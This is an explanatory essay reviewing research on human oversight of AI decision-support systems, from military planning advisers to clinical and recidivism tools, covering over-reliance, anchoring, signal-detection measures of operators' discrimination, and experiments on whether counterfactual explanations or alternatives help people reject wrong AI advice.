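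The claim is convincing for planning software and weaker for software that recommends targets. The directive lists drawing an operator's attention to potential targets and prioritising those already selected among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, so it is likely to cover a recommender built into a weapon. Where the directive does not apply, the law of armed conflict still binds the commander who orders an attack, whatever software she consulted. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI also call for its personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care. But these rules concern the commander's conduct and do not specify what advisory software must show her.

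Several proposals would extend human control beyond weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued since 2019 for human control and judgement wherever AI informs decisions with serious consequences for people's lives, including through decision support in war. Under a non-binding political declaration that the United States launched in 2023, which covers all military AI capabilities, states should train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and to reduce the risk of over-reliance. The philosophical framework of tracking and tracing applies to any AI system. Kozlovski classes Lavender and Maven, two military systems that provide targeting recommendations, as decision support, along with tools for courts and welfare offices.

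Applying tracking and tracing to a planning adviser would mean examining what happened before its list of plans reached the commander. If the software generated forty plans and displayed three, she has full authority to choose among those three but no effective power over the other thirty-seven unless she can call them up, find out why the software dropped them, or have it score a plan of her own.

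## Why might seeing alternatives protect judgment, and how can that be tested?

A commander who can call up all forty plans may still approve the one at the top of the list. Seeing the others protects her judgement only if it changes how she thinks about the top plan. It might make her less inclined to settle on that plan, give her the comparison she already had in mind, show her that the choice is close, or make the advice easier to check.

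### What a visible alternative could change

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer you see. A doctor who reads "intensive care" before she opens the patient's record may look mostly for signs that support it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier work in which people made better decisions if they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. A second option on the screen might have a similar but weaker effect, since the doctor then has two answers to find evidence for. Some clinicians already use a stricter version in which they must explicitly rule out an alternative, a step the doctor can skip if the screen only lists the monitored ward as another option.

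The alternative may also be the operator's foil, the option she already had in mind, so that the comparison addresses her actual disagreement. But the comparison can steer her away from wrong advice only if the foil is better. In a 2024 exercise-recommendation experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, over-reliance, or following wrong advice, was about as common among people who read contrastive explanations as among people who read one-sided ones. The researchers suspect that their design explains this result. Whenever the recommendation was wrong, the foil was even worse, so people who weighed the two sensibly ended up with the recommendation.

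A ranked list can reveal a near tie, and its scores can help a doctor judge how much evidence she needs to reverse the advice. Suppose the list scores intensive care at 0.52 and a monitored ward at 0.48, and these are accurate probabilities that each placement is the best one. The odds favour intensive care by only about 1.1 to 1. If the doctor knows a fact that the adviser doesn't, and it is twice as likely when the monitored ward is best, she should change her decision. If the scores were 0.90 and 0.10, the odds would be 9 to 1 and the same fact should not change it. A doctor with twenty patients could use the scores to decide which of them deserve a second look. But if the adviser wrongly scores intensive care at 0.90 because of a mislabelled blood sample, using the scores this way would draw her attention away from the patient who most needs it.

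An alternative can also make checking easier. The doctor has to read the whole record to judge "intensive care" from scratch, but if she is comparing it with the monitored ward, she only has to look for whatever separates the two. A counterfactual explanation narrows the search further, to a single reading such as lactate. Neither the exercise experiment nor the 2021 one isolates this effect, but a series of experiments with mazes comes close.

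### When checking is worth the effort

Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did little to stop people following wrong advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is often a strategic choice. People can engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the advice, or they can simply follow the advice. Engaging takes time and mental effort but brings benefits such as pay or professional pride. People tend to engage when the benefits outweigh the time and effort, though they may not weigh them consciously.

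Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser is right 80% of the time, and that checking its advice raises the chance of a right decision to 95%. Checking is then worthwhile if the effort matters less to the operator than a 15-percentage-point better chance of being right. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by reducing that effort. An explanation that takes as long to work through as the task itself doesn't help, and Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier explanations failed.

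To test the account, they asked online participants which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, that path ran through a wall. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. Of the 340 people in the first study, half got 30 small and medium mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions. The other half got 15 large ones, three of them with wrong suggestions. Later studies replaced the highlighted path with a written list of turns, or varied the bonus for each correct answer between 1 cent and 50 cents.

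| Comparison | Maze | Estimated fall in over-reliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written path | 25 × 25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
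| Highlighted path instead of written path | 50 × 50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

These figures are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points, and an interval that includes zero means no clear difference. The highlighted path clearly reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which were hardest to solve alone. The written path contained the same information, but people who had it followed wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In a separate study of 76 people, participants were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path than for a written one, which suggests that they noticed the difference in effort.

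The researchers also tried making errors as obvious as possible. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true rate of following wrong suggestions may well be above zero, but the result fits the idea that people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong.

A highlighted path that runs through a maze wall proves that the advice is wrong, and few real advisers can give explanations that expose errors so conclusively. Vasconcelos and colleagues call their own explanations "perfect" and say that real systems do not provide such ideal ones. None of their displays highlighted a path to a second exit. The maze experiments are therefore good evidence that making advice easy to check reduces over-reliance, but only indirect evidence for showing alternatives. A counterfactual about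 lactate helps the doctor catch a faulty reading with little effort, but it gives her no easy way to find out whether the adviser's rule gives lactate too much weight.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing instead interrupts quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision. In the 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. In two ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click to see them, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds.

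When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using the ordinary designs followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With forcing, these figures were 48% and 27%. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all meals, forcing did not improve results. People got both parts of the answer right 33% of the time with forcing and 35% with the ordinary designs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures were well above the 17% for people without AI.

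Every AI display in this experiment already included a ranked list of the four best substitutes, with each one's carbohydrate saving and similarity in flavour. These alternatives could not have helped much when the advice was wrong, because the AI made its mistake before ranking them. If it overlooked the rice, for instance, all four substitutes were for another ingredient, so the list did not include the better choice.

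Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction could discard them. Among participants who enjoy effortful thinking, the share of fully correct answers when the advice was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Deciding first has its own drawback, because people become attached to their answers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. When people's answers differed from the AI's, they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but accepted right advice only 34% of the time. Rejecting right advice, called under-reliance, did more harm here than accepting wrong advice, since the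 AI was right in 77% of cases. Deciding first also does not always reduce over-reliance. In the 2024 exercise experiment, people who saw a contrastive explanation after making an initial choice followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a one-sided explanation from the start.

Berger and colleagues prefer the other arrangement that Barot recommends, in which the person and the AI answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, even though nobody was shown alternatives. It requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

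### How alternatives can do harm

Alternatives meant to reduce anchoring may also cause it. An operator who sees three options may stop looking for a fourth, and may also adopt the adviser's ranking. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) mathematically models an algorithm that shows a person its top few items and lets them pick one. In the extreme case, the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and adds only errors in reading it. The pair is then always less accurate than the algorithm alone, however many items the person sees. The most accurate design may be to show a single item, which abolishes the override by leaving the choice entirely to the algorithm. Real operators have their own knowledge and will seldom be so passive, but the result shows that a longer list does not protect judgment if the operator adds nothing independent.

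Each extra option also takes effort to evaluate, so *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to avoid showing too many. It also suggests listing the most likely option first and, where it suits the product, selecting it in advance so that people need not read the rest. This is sensible for choosing a photo filter, but in a hospital it would remove the comparison that the list was supposed to prompt. On the cost-benefit account, people should be more inclined to simply follow the advice when an alternative takes more work to assess than it saves.

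Any explanation can also persuade, whatever its content. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which explanations with no useful information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones did. Similarly, an older study found that people asking to use a photocopier got more cooperation if they added that they had to make copies, although this gave almost no new information. A list of rejected options might likewise reassure an operator that the adviser has been thorough, even if she reads none of them. Miller responds to the problem of persuasion by dropping the recommendation altogether, a design that *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tests.

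### Why an override rate says little

A display could make operators more careful, more suspicious or more compliant, so it matters how researchers measure its effect. Counting overrides is a poor method, though it is the obvious one. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two doctors, Asha and Ben, each override it 25 times. Asha rejects 15 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones, while Ben rejects 5 wrong and 20 right. Suppose also that a doctor who rejects a wrong recommendation always makes the right decision instead, as must happen when there are only two options.

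Asha keeps 70 right recommendations and corrects 15 wrong ones, so she gets 85 cases right. Ben keeps 60 and corrects 5, so he gets 65 right. Someone who followed every recommendation would get 80. Asha and Ben have the same override rate, but she does better than the adviser and he does worse.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well an operator distinguishes wrong advice from right advice from how readily she overrides. An override rate mixes the two together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people overseeing AI. Here, the "signal" is wrong advice. Each recommendation leaves the operator with some degree of doubt. The theory assumes that her doubts about right advice form a bell curve, and that her doubts about wrong advice form another of the same width, usually centred on greater doubt.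 She overrides whenever her doubt passes a threshold.

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is how far her cutoff lies above the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations she rejects and F the share of right ones she rejects. With the midpoint as zero, the curves are centred on d′/2 and −d′/2, so

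H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let z be the reverse of Φ, which turns a share back into a position on the curve. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Asha rejects 15 of 20 wrong recommendations and 10 of 80 right ones, so H is 0.75 and F is 0.125. The corresponding positions are 0.67 and −1.15. For Ben, H and F are both 0.25, and both positions are −0.67.

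| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong advice rejected (H) | 75% | 25% |
| Right advice rejected (F) | 12.5% | 25% |
| Right decisions out of 100 | 85 | 65 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.82 | 0 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Ben's d′ of zero means that he can't tell wrong advice from right. He rejects a quarter of each, and would do as well on average by choosing 25 cases at random. His threshold, c, is higher than Asha's although they override equally often, so the override rate doesn't determine c either.

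Suppose a new display made Asha more suspicious but no more perceptive, so that her d′ stayed at 1.82 and her c fell to 0. She would reject about 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, one more than before, and 14 or 15 of the 80 right ones. Her total of correct decisions would drop from 85 to about 82. A researcher who looked only at wrong advice would correctly report that the display had reduced over-reliance, but might wrongly conclude that it had improved her decisions.

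Where should the threshold be? *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for a person checking AI work. They should intervene when their evidence is at least β* times as likely under an error as under a correct output, where

β* = (chance the advice is right ÷ chance it is wrong) × (what is at stake in keeping right advice ÷ what is at stake in catching wrong advice)

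The stakes include both the value of acting correctly and the harm of failing to. If the stakes are the same for wrong and right recommendations, β* is 80/20 = 4, and Asha's best threshold is the natural logarithm of 4 divided by her d′, or 0.76. At that threshold, she would reject about 11 wrong recommendations and 4 right ones, and get about 87 cases right. So if all mistakes are equally bad, she should override less than she does. If catching an error matters four times as much as keeping right advice, β* falls to 1 and her best threshold to 0, so the suspicious display is an improvement.

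For Ben, no threshold beats following every recommendation when the stakes are equal, because his overrides are unrelated to whether the recommendation is wrong. Training him to be more sceptical would make his results worse. A useful alternative would have to give him a reason to doubt the recommendations that are wrong.

Berger and colleagues used the same two measures but counted following correct advice as a hit, so their threshold runs in the opposite direction. They concluded that people cannot discriminate well enough between correct and incorrect advice. Four of their datasets also included a total of 16 conditions in which the AI gave explanations, and these showed no clear overall rise in discrimination.

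### More to look at, the same discrimination

An experiment with used-car listings shows how easily a more detailed display can seem to help judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge 16 listings each, deciding whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers, and the AI's overall verdict was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only that verdict. A second group also saw two separate AI verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and the other on the technical details alone. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with its own explanation.

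Participants overrode 30.5% of the recommendations. Overrides of right advice made up 20.8% of all recommendations and overrides of wrong advice 9.7%, so about two in three overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The table compares the plainest display with the richest. Its last two rows apply the formulas above to each group's combined rates.

| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts and explanations |
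|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Correct decisions rose by five points, mainly because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Their ability to tell good advice from bad was very low and barely changed. Both groups would have scored higher, at 75%, by following every recommendation. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same display would probably have lowered their scores.

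Showing the separate verdicts changed participants' decisions when the verdicts agreed with each other. On those listings, participants who saw them followed right advice 80.0% of the time instead of 70.8%, and rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or conflicted. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

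When the two verdicts conflicted, one of them contradicted the overall recommendation, so participants could see an alternative. This made almost no difference to how often they rejected wrong advice, which was 46.7% of the time when they could see the conflict and 46.2% when they could not. Nobody had told them what a conflict meant, and each explanation gave reasons for its own verdict without saying why the other one differed. A contrastive explanation might have worked better, but this experiment didn't include one.

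The pool contained only 16 listings with wrong advice, and the four groups did not differ statistically significantly on them, so a modest change in discrimination could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts, so it is unclear whether participants ignored the alternatives or read and dismissed them.

### What a clean test needs

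To isolate the effect of an alternative, a researcher has to compare the same recommendation with and without it, both when the recommendation is right and when it is wrong. The researcher should randomly assign who sees the alternative. If seeing it leads people to reject more wrong advice but no more right advice, discrimination has improved. If they reject more of both, they may just have become more suspicious, and the researcher can use d′ and c to measure how much of the change is suspicion. Mishra and colleagues came close to this standard for separate verdicts. They generated all the advice beforehand, and the explanation of the overall verdict had the same wording in both groups that saw it.

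The quality of the alternative has to vary too. When the advice is wrong, the alternative should sometimes be the right answer and sometimes another mistake. The 2024 exercise experiment lacked this variation. When the advice is right, any alternative is worse, and a tempting one will show whether the display creates under-reliance on the advice. Another group could see text of the same length with no useful content, to separate the effect of the alternative from the reassurance that any explanation provides.

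Researchers need to score the final decision as well as the rejection of the AI's advice. In the meal experiment, people in the forcing designs who received wrong advice chose a different wrong ingredient 26% of the time, so these overrides were not productive. This can't happen when there are only two options, which makes two-option experiments easy to analyse, but they can't test whether people who reject wrong advice can then find the right answer.

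A test must include enough wrong advice to measure how often participants reject it. A participant who rejected all three wrong suggestions in the large mazes would have an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds half a case to the number of rejections and one to the number of cases. Three out of three then becomes 3.5/4, or 0.875. This makes the calculation possible, but three cases still provide very little information about one person, and the paper advises combining several tests.

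Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add that a good test should measure what was achievable. They point to a contradiction in earlier research. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed it too little. Yet most of their mistakes come from following wrong advice, which suggests they followed it too much. Part of the problem is that following advice with an 80% chance of being right is reasonable, even though the advice will be wrong one time in five. Counting each of those errors as over-reliance penalises people for not knowing the answer in advance.

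Their solution starts with two reference points. The baseline is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's, and picks the answer more likely to be right. Suppose the baseline is 80 and the benchmark 90, and an operator scores 83. A rational decision-maker who had to side with the AI as often as the operator does might score 87. Of the ten points available, the operator loses three by following the AI too often or too rarely, and four by following it in the wrong cases. A better sense of the AI's accuracy might recover the three points, while showing her an alternative is meant mainly to recover the four. The calculation requires the operator's answer to each case before she sees any advice, and many experiments never collect it.

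Few studies meet all of these conditions. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 published experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that used objective measures of whether people followed AI advice when they should. The measures differed so much that results were hard to compare. The reviewers classed the interventions' effect as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent in six. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices.

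Organisations that must show regulators their oversight works face the same problem on a smaller budget. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take far more resources. A checklist can confirm in a minute that the hospital's screen has a reject button and a list of alternatives. To find out whether its doctors are more like Asha or Ben, the hospital would need a large set of past cases with known outcomes, including many in which the adviser was wrong, and several hours of each doctor's time.

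## Do people reject wrong advice more often when told what would change it?

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports the most direct test of this question. Seven therapists, with an average of about 13 years of experience in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students with none watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth as if drinking. They judged whether each patient had the full range of motion and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk. A neural network trained on recordings of other patients gave its own rating.

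Participants used two displays, in random order, and made eight judgements with each. One display showed the network's rating and a chart of the three movement features that had counted most, comparing the patient's affected side with the unaffected one. The other added counterfactual explanations in text, generated by DiCE. For example, one explanation was that the rating would fall from full to limited range of motion if a shoulder measurement dropped to 0.65 and an elbow measurement to 0.19. Each time, participants gave a rating before they saw the network's, and could then revise their own.

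The study compares a feature explanation with the same explanation plus counterfactuals. No display showed the network's rating alone, so the results can't show whether counterfactuals are better than no explanation. The counterfactual display also gave people more to read. They took 75 seconds per judgement with it and 57 without it, and the extra time may itself have made them more careful.

### What the 21% counts

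Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21%. Their detailed counts show that this figure is the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136. With the counterfactuals, participants rejected 39 more wrong outputs but also 10 more right ones. The table splits these changes by group. The percentages are shares of the wrong or right outputs that each group saw with each display.

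| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wrong outputs rejected | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) | 39 of 85 (46%) |
| Extra right outputs rejected | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) | 10 of 51 (20%) |
| Net gain in right decisions | 5 | 24 | 29 |

The students rejected wrong outputs much more often and right ones only a little more often, which suggests they got better at telling the two apart. The therapists' rejections rose by almost the same share for both, which is roughly what general suspicion would produce. Their ability to tell the two apart may still have changed, since that also depends on the starting rates. The therapists' results matter more to a hospital, but there were only seven therapists.

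General suspicion paid off in this study because the network was right in only three of the eight cases that came with each display. Someone who rejected every output without looking would have been right five times out of eight. The errors were genuine ones, which is a strength, but Lee and Chew selected cases so that errors were in the majority. In ordinary testing the same network did far better, with F1 scores of about 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation. (F1 is a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms.)

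If operators changed their behaviour in the same way with an adviser that is right in 80 of 100 cases, they would reject about 9 more of the 20 wrong recommendations and about 16 more of the 80 right ones. They would therefore make about 7 fewer right decisions. The gains and losses would cancel out for an adviser that is right about 70% of the time. People might be less suspicious of a better adviser, but this experiment can't show whether they would be.

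The benefit of counterfactuals looks more modest when participants' final ratings are compared with their own first ratings. When the network was wrong, seeing its output with the feature display lowered the therapists' F1 score by 8.6 points and the students' by 18.0. With counterfactuals, the losses were smaller, at 2.8 and 14.0 points, but both groups would still have done better on these cases without any AI.

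These losses are hard to reconcile with the table. When the network was wrong, the students answered correctly 56 percentage points more often with counterfactuals, yet their loss from consulting the network was only 4 points smaller. The loss is measured in F1, which is not a percentage of right answers, so the two figures cannot be compared exactly. Still, a mismatch this large suggests that much of the 56-point gap existed before the students saw the network's output. The cases that came with counterfactuals may have been easier to judge by eye.

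The trust ratings have a similar weakness. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 73.78 with the feature display and 45.20 with the counterfactual one. Since the network was right in 37.5% of cases, the lower rating was closer to its actual accuracy. But anything that put people off the system would also have lowered their trust. Participants found the counterfactual display more frustrating and more effortful, and one therapist said it "could be more confusing", which may have lowered trust without helping anyone notice errors.

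### Four outcomes that often share a name

Participants rated the feature display more useful and said they would be more willing to use it in practice, but they rejected more wrong outputs with the counterfactual display. Whether an explanation "works" depends on which outcome a study measures, and researchers measure at least four.

When the doctor in the hospital example is told that a lactate of 3 would have changed the advice, she may like the explanation, learn to predict what the adviser will recommend for the next patient, or change her decision about the current one. An override is productive only if it changes a wrong decision to a right one, and none of these effects guarantees that. She could predict every recommendation and still not know when the adviser's rule fails. She could also move a patient who needs intensive care to the monitored ward because the counterfactual made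 the advice look fragile.

### Better on the errors, no better overall

A larger experiment did include people who saw the advice without an explanation. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, asked 559 online workers in the United States to estimate, from 0 to 10, how likely each of 30 real defendants from public records was to commit another crime before trial. The advice came from a model that used age, criminal record and current charge. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, it would score the reoffender higher about 68% of the time.

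One group saw only the defendant's profile, and a second also saw the model's risk score. Two more groups saw the score with three DiCE counterfactuals, which were altered profiles that would have changed the score from high risk to low or medium risk, or the reverse. DiCE could alter any of the six inputs in the "diverse" version, but only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge in the "selective" version. The last two groups saw the score with a list of the features that had raised or lowered it. One of these groups saw the full list, and the other saw only the strongest feature in each direction.

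Ibrahim and colleagues scored each estimate as one minus its squared error. Someone who answered 7 out of 10 for a defendant who did reoffend was off by 0.3 and scored 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. The model alone averaged 0.80. People who saw its estimate without an explanation averaged 0.76, compared with 0.75 for diverse counterfactuals, 0.74 for selective ones, 0.76 for the full feature list and 0.75 for the short one. All of these groups did better than people without the model, but none of the explanations significantly improved on showing the estimate alone.

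The result was different in cases where the model was wrong, meaning that it had rated a defendant who did not reoffend as high risk, or the reverse. In these cases, diverse counterfactuals led to significantly better estimates than the score alone did, and none of the other explanations helped. The group shown diverse counterfactuals was also the only one whose opinions of the model's accuracy tracked the accuracy they had experienced.

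This is the best evidence in these experiments that counterfactuals help people with wrong advice, because the comparison group saw the same advice without any explanation. However, the counterfactual group's overall average was no higher. Either its gains on the model's errors were too small to affect the average, or it lost about as much on the cases the model got right. The second could happen if people gave every score a little less weight, without getting better at telling good scores from bad ones. The result also needs to be replicated because it is one significant finding among many comparisons.

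Participants in every group also lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. They saw each defendant's race, which the model did not use. The gap was 0.15 points on the 10-point scale when participants saw only the score and 0.59 points when they saw diverse counterfactuals. Some participants explained that they expected algorithms to be biased against Black people and corrected for it. That suspicion may be reasonable for risk tools in general, but the counterfactuals gave participants no evidence about race, because race was not a feature DiCE could change.

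Participants' comments show how a counterfactual can help. One noticed that more juvenile charges would have lowered a defendant's risk score, and concluded that the model was "off base". Another sensibly lowered their own estimate whenever a defendant was close to the age at which the model's score would have dropped.

Other participants stopped reading the counterfactuals because the altered profiles were too different from the real defendant, with very different ages or many more convictions. One complained that they described "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". This may be partly because DiCE looks for varied counterfactuals. Yet only the version that allowed more variety helped participants when the model was wrong.

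### Helpful to read, no better for predicting

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, measured separately how helpful people found explanations and how well they learned from them. Across four experiments with 720 people, participants studied 16 decisions by an app and rated how helpful each explanation was. Then they judged 16 new cases without seeing the app's decisions. The app decided whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or, for other participants, whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe to handle.

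Half of the explanations were counterfactual, such as "Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more". The other half stated the same facts as a cause, such as "Zoe was under the limit because she drank little". Celar and Byrne expected the counterfactuals to give people more information because, according to a theory Byrne developed, someone who reads one pictures both what happened and the alternative, while someone who reads a causal statement initially pictures only what happened. Picturing both possibilities also takes more effort.

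In two experiments, participants predicted what the app would decide in the new cases. In the other two, they imagined the details were their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The researchers measured "accuracy" as agreement with the app, so when the app was wrong, low "accuracy" meant people were resisting its errors.

| Task in the new cases | App's decisions | Agreement, alcohol | Agreement, chemicals | Counterfactual or causal? |
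|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app | All right | 66% | 56% | No difference |
| Decide for oneself | All right | 63% | 57% | Higher with counterfactuals |
| Predict the app | All wrong | 42% | 52% | No difference |
| Decide for oneself | All wrong | 43% | 53% | No difference |

In the first experiment, participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app no better with them. In the second, counterfactuals did bring people's own decisions closer to the app's correct ones, but the effect was small and depended on the case. Counterfactuals helped when the real outcome was good, and causal explanations helped when it was bad. In both situations, the more useful explanation mentioned being over the limit or unsafe, so the benefit may have come from naming the danger rather than from the counterfactual form.

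The experiments with a faulty app come closer to testing how people respond to wrong advice. Participants agreed with the app less often about alcohol, which they knew something about, than about chemicals, where their answers were close to guessing. The form of the explanation made no difference. The faulty explanations about alcohol were plainly absurd, implying, for example, that drinking less would put someone over the limit, and people could recognise this from either wording. Neither wording gave them a way to check the explanations about unfamiliar chemicals.

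Participants in these experiments did not see the app's advice when they decided, so the results measure what they had learned and only indirectly whether they would override a recommendation. Every participant had also seen one form of explanation or the other. An earlier study by Warren and colleagues, using a similar alcohol app, included a group that saw no explanations. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) report in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that people in that study answered 63.6% of new cases correctly after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% with neither. Kenny and colleagues class this as a test of how well an explanation teaches, and treat helping people decide when to rely on an AI as a separate purpose with its own measure.

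### Letting people ask their own "what if"

Perhaps people learn little from counterfactuals because a program chooses which ones they see. A doctor who doubts the lactate reading might learn more by varying it herself. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 64 students in technical subjects.

The students spent 30 minutes working out how a classifier used five features, labelled only A to E so that outside knowledge couldn't help. Only three of the features affected the result. Each click produced ten counterfactuals for one of ten cases, and all students could click as often as they liked. The program kept its settings fixed for one group and varied them at random for a second. The third group used sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

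| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (cases opened plus sets generated) | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Measured understanding, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they did no better on a test of how well they understood the classifier. The test required students to identify which features mattered, predict how the classifier would sort new cases, and say which change would reverse its decision. The groups did not differ even on the last part, for which counterfactuals should be especially good preparation. Satisfaction was about the same in all three groups, while frustration was highest with the sliders. The students with control excluded features in a third of the available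 settings, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as a way of making the task manageable.

The experiment had about 21 students per group and used a classifier simple enough for everyone to score well, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also gave students no advice to accept or reject. It does show that activity is a poor measure of understanding. A hospital that logged how often doctors opened a "what if" panel would learn that they were using it, but not whether they understood the adviser.

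*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) reports a game-based experiment that seems to contradict this result. Players had to find a healthy diet for an alien creature by choosing leaves from five plants. After a failed attempt, two of the three groups could press a help button for a counterfactual that fitted limits they had set. One group's counterfactuals came from DiCE and the other's from UFCE, a method designed around such user feedback. Among the 70 players in the final analysis, both groups scored higher than players without explanations and were better at identifying which plants mattered. The UFCE group also scored higher than the DiCE group.

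The difference comes largely from the task. A counterfactual in this game describes a diet that would succeed, which nearly gives the player the answer, while players without the button got no help. Like the refused borrower, the player only wants a different output. But learning what would have made the adviser recommend a ward does not tell a doctor whether a ward is right for the patient.

### When a counterfactual makes people follow the AI more

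Counterfactuals can also increase reliance. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 online participants to estimate house prices with help from a model trained on data that imitated the Dutch market. Participants saw no explanation, a list of feature importances, or one of two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gave exact values that would have lowered the model's estimate by €50,000. An interval counterfactual gave a range for each value. In the hospital, for example, a point counterfactual might give a lactate of 2.9, and an interval counterfactual might give a range from 2.7 to 2.9.

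The experiment measured different outcomes on three sets of houses. For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate and its explanation before giving their own estimate. For the next 20, they saw only the house and guessed both its true price and the model's estimate. For the last 30, they chose whether to set the price themselves or let the AI do it, and their chance of winning a gift card depended on their accuracy.

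Participants who saw interval counterfactuals estimated the prices of the first 20 houses more accurately than people without explanations. Point counterfactuals and feature importances did not significantly improve accuracy. In the second part, no group was significantly better than another at predicting the price or the model's output. In the third, when participants could see all ten features of a house, those who had seen intervals handed the decision to the AI more often than people without explanations. The groups did not differ when the researchers hid three of the features.

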